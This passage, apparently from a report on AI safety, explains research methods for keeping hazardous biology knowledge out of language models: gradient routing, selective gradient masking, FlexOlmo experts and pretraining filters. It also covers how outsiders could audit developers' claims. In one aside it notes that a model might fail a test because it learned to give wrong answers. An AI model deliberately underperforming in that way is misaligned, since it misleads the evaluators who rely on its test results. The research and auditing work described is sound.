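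Running 20 separate language models is too expensive for most purposes, so researchers have looked for ways to confine knowledge within a single model. *Gradient Routing* (2024) controls which weights a piece of text can change. In one experiment, the researchers chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and trained a model with 0.7 billion weights so that what it learned from those tokens went into a small set of neurons. They then removed those neurons. Even after some retraining on virology, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology than before the removal, compared with 0.032 higher on general text. The removal was therefore selective, although a list of 20 tokens is a crude way to define a field.

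Shilov and colleagues improved on this with selective gradient masking, in work done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of text differently during training:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved part.
- For text labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
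- Unlabelled text can change the whole model, as in ordinary training.

After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero. The developer can also keep a copy of the full model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

### What happens to unlabelled documents

A document that a filter misses affects the model as much as any other. Selective gradient masking can reduce that effect because, once the reserved part of the model has specialized in the unwanted subject, even unlabelled text on that subject changes that part more than the rest. Shilov and colleagues observed this when they measured how strongly different texts would update each part.

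To find out how much still leaked, they trained a model of 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If that rate applied to the 1,000 hazardous documents, the remaining model would learn as much from 200 unlabelled ones as an ordinary model would from one or two.

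That rate is probably too optimistic for hazardous knowledge, because a dangerous virology paper is harder to tell from a harmless one than Spanish is from English. In a second test, closer to the real problem, the researchers trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, and relied on Wikipedia's imperfect topic labels. They then measured how much biology text the model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

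| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Editing with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. A model edited with RMU after training needed about a tenth of that amount to catch up, while models filtered or masked during training needed roughly two thirds. Masking was only slightly more durable than leaving out the biology articles, but it preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. However, masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

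These models were too small for useful results on WMDP, and Shilov and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. Leakage decreased as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but frontier models are thousands of times larger. The researchers expect the method to be as vulnerable as filtering to information in the prompt.

Selective gradient masking is also not exact unlearning. Unlabelled text passes through the whole model during training, including the reserved part, so what the reserved part has learned affects how that text changes the other weights. Deleting the reserved part can't undo those changes. A developer using this method could say it had removed most of a capability, but not that the remaining weights were free of the documents' influence.

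*FlexOlmo* (2025) separates the data more completely. Each data owner trains an "expert", a module of a larger language model, on its own closed dataset. The developer combines the experts without training them together, and can later leave any out without retraining. The researchers tested models of up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding other owners' experts to one trained on public data improved results by an average of 41% in relative terms.

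*FlexOlmo* is closer to SISA than selective gradient masking is, because a dataset used to train only one expert affects only that expert. It is meant to let owners withdraw their data, but a developer could also train a separate expert on hazardous biology and then leave it out. Any hazardous documents missed in the public data would still affect the general expert, which was trained on that data.

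### What developers claim and what outsiders can check

In 2025, the largest developers did not claim to have made their models incapable of helping with weapons. O'Brien and colleagues quote several of the developers' documents. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or produce such weapons. OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind wrote that a successor to its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview might reach a critical level within months. These are reasons for safeguards around a model, and by giving them the developers concede that the knowledge may still be inside it.

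Some developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have said they filtered harmful content from their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these statements gave precise details of what the company filtered, how, how much it removed or how it measured success. Such a statement could describe anything from a short list of forbidden words to a filter as thorough as the one O'Brien and colleagues used.

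| Claim | Evidence offered | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "We edited the knowledge out of the model" | Test scores and, in better studies, attempts to recover the knowledge | With the weights, whether the knowledge returns after further training. Without them, only the model's answers |
| "We left the data out" | From O'Brien and colleagues, code and models trained with and without filtering. From Chen and colleagues, test results. From the developers' statements of 2025, few details | For the published models, the whole comparison. For a commercial model, mainly whether it seems ignorant |
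| "We confined the knowledge and deleted that part" | Experiments on small models | With the weights from before and after, whether the part is gone and whether the knowledge returns after further training |

Comparing filtered and unfiltered models shows what the filter achieved. A commercial model may fail a biology test because its filter worked, because it was too small to learn the subject, or because it learned to give wrong answers. A developer could settle this by training two smaller models, one with its filter and one without, and letting outside testers try to restore the knowledge in both.

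A developer has good reason not to publish the documents it removed, since the collection would be useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution. But a developer could publish the share of documents removed and the filter's error rates without that risk, and cryptographic proofs might eventually let it show, without revealing the data, that it applied the filter.

Inspectors with confidential access to the training data could look for hazardous documents themselves, but they would learn little from random samples. If they read 3,000 random documents and found nothing hazardous, they could be 95% confident that such documents made up less than about 0.1% of the data. In a collection of 400 million, there could still be 400,000 of them. To show with the same confidence that there were fewer than 1,000, they would have to read about 1.2 million documents and find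 none. They would do better to search for methods and papers that specialists already consider dangerous, and check what the filter did with each one.
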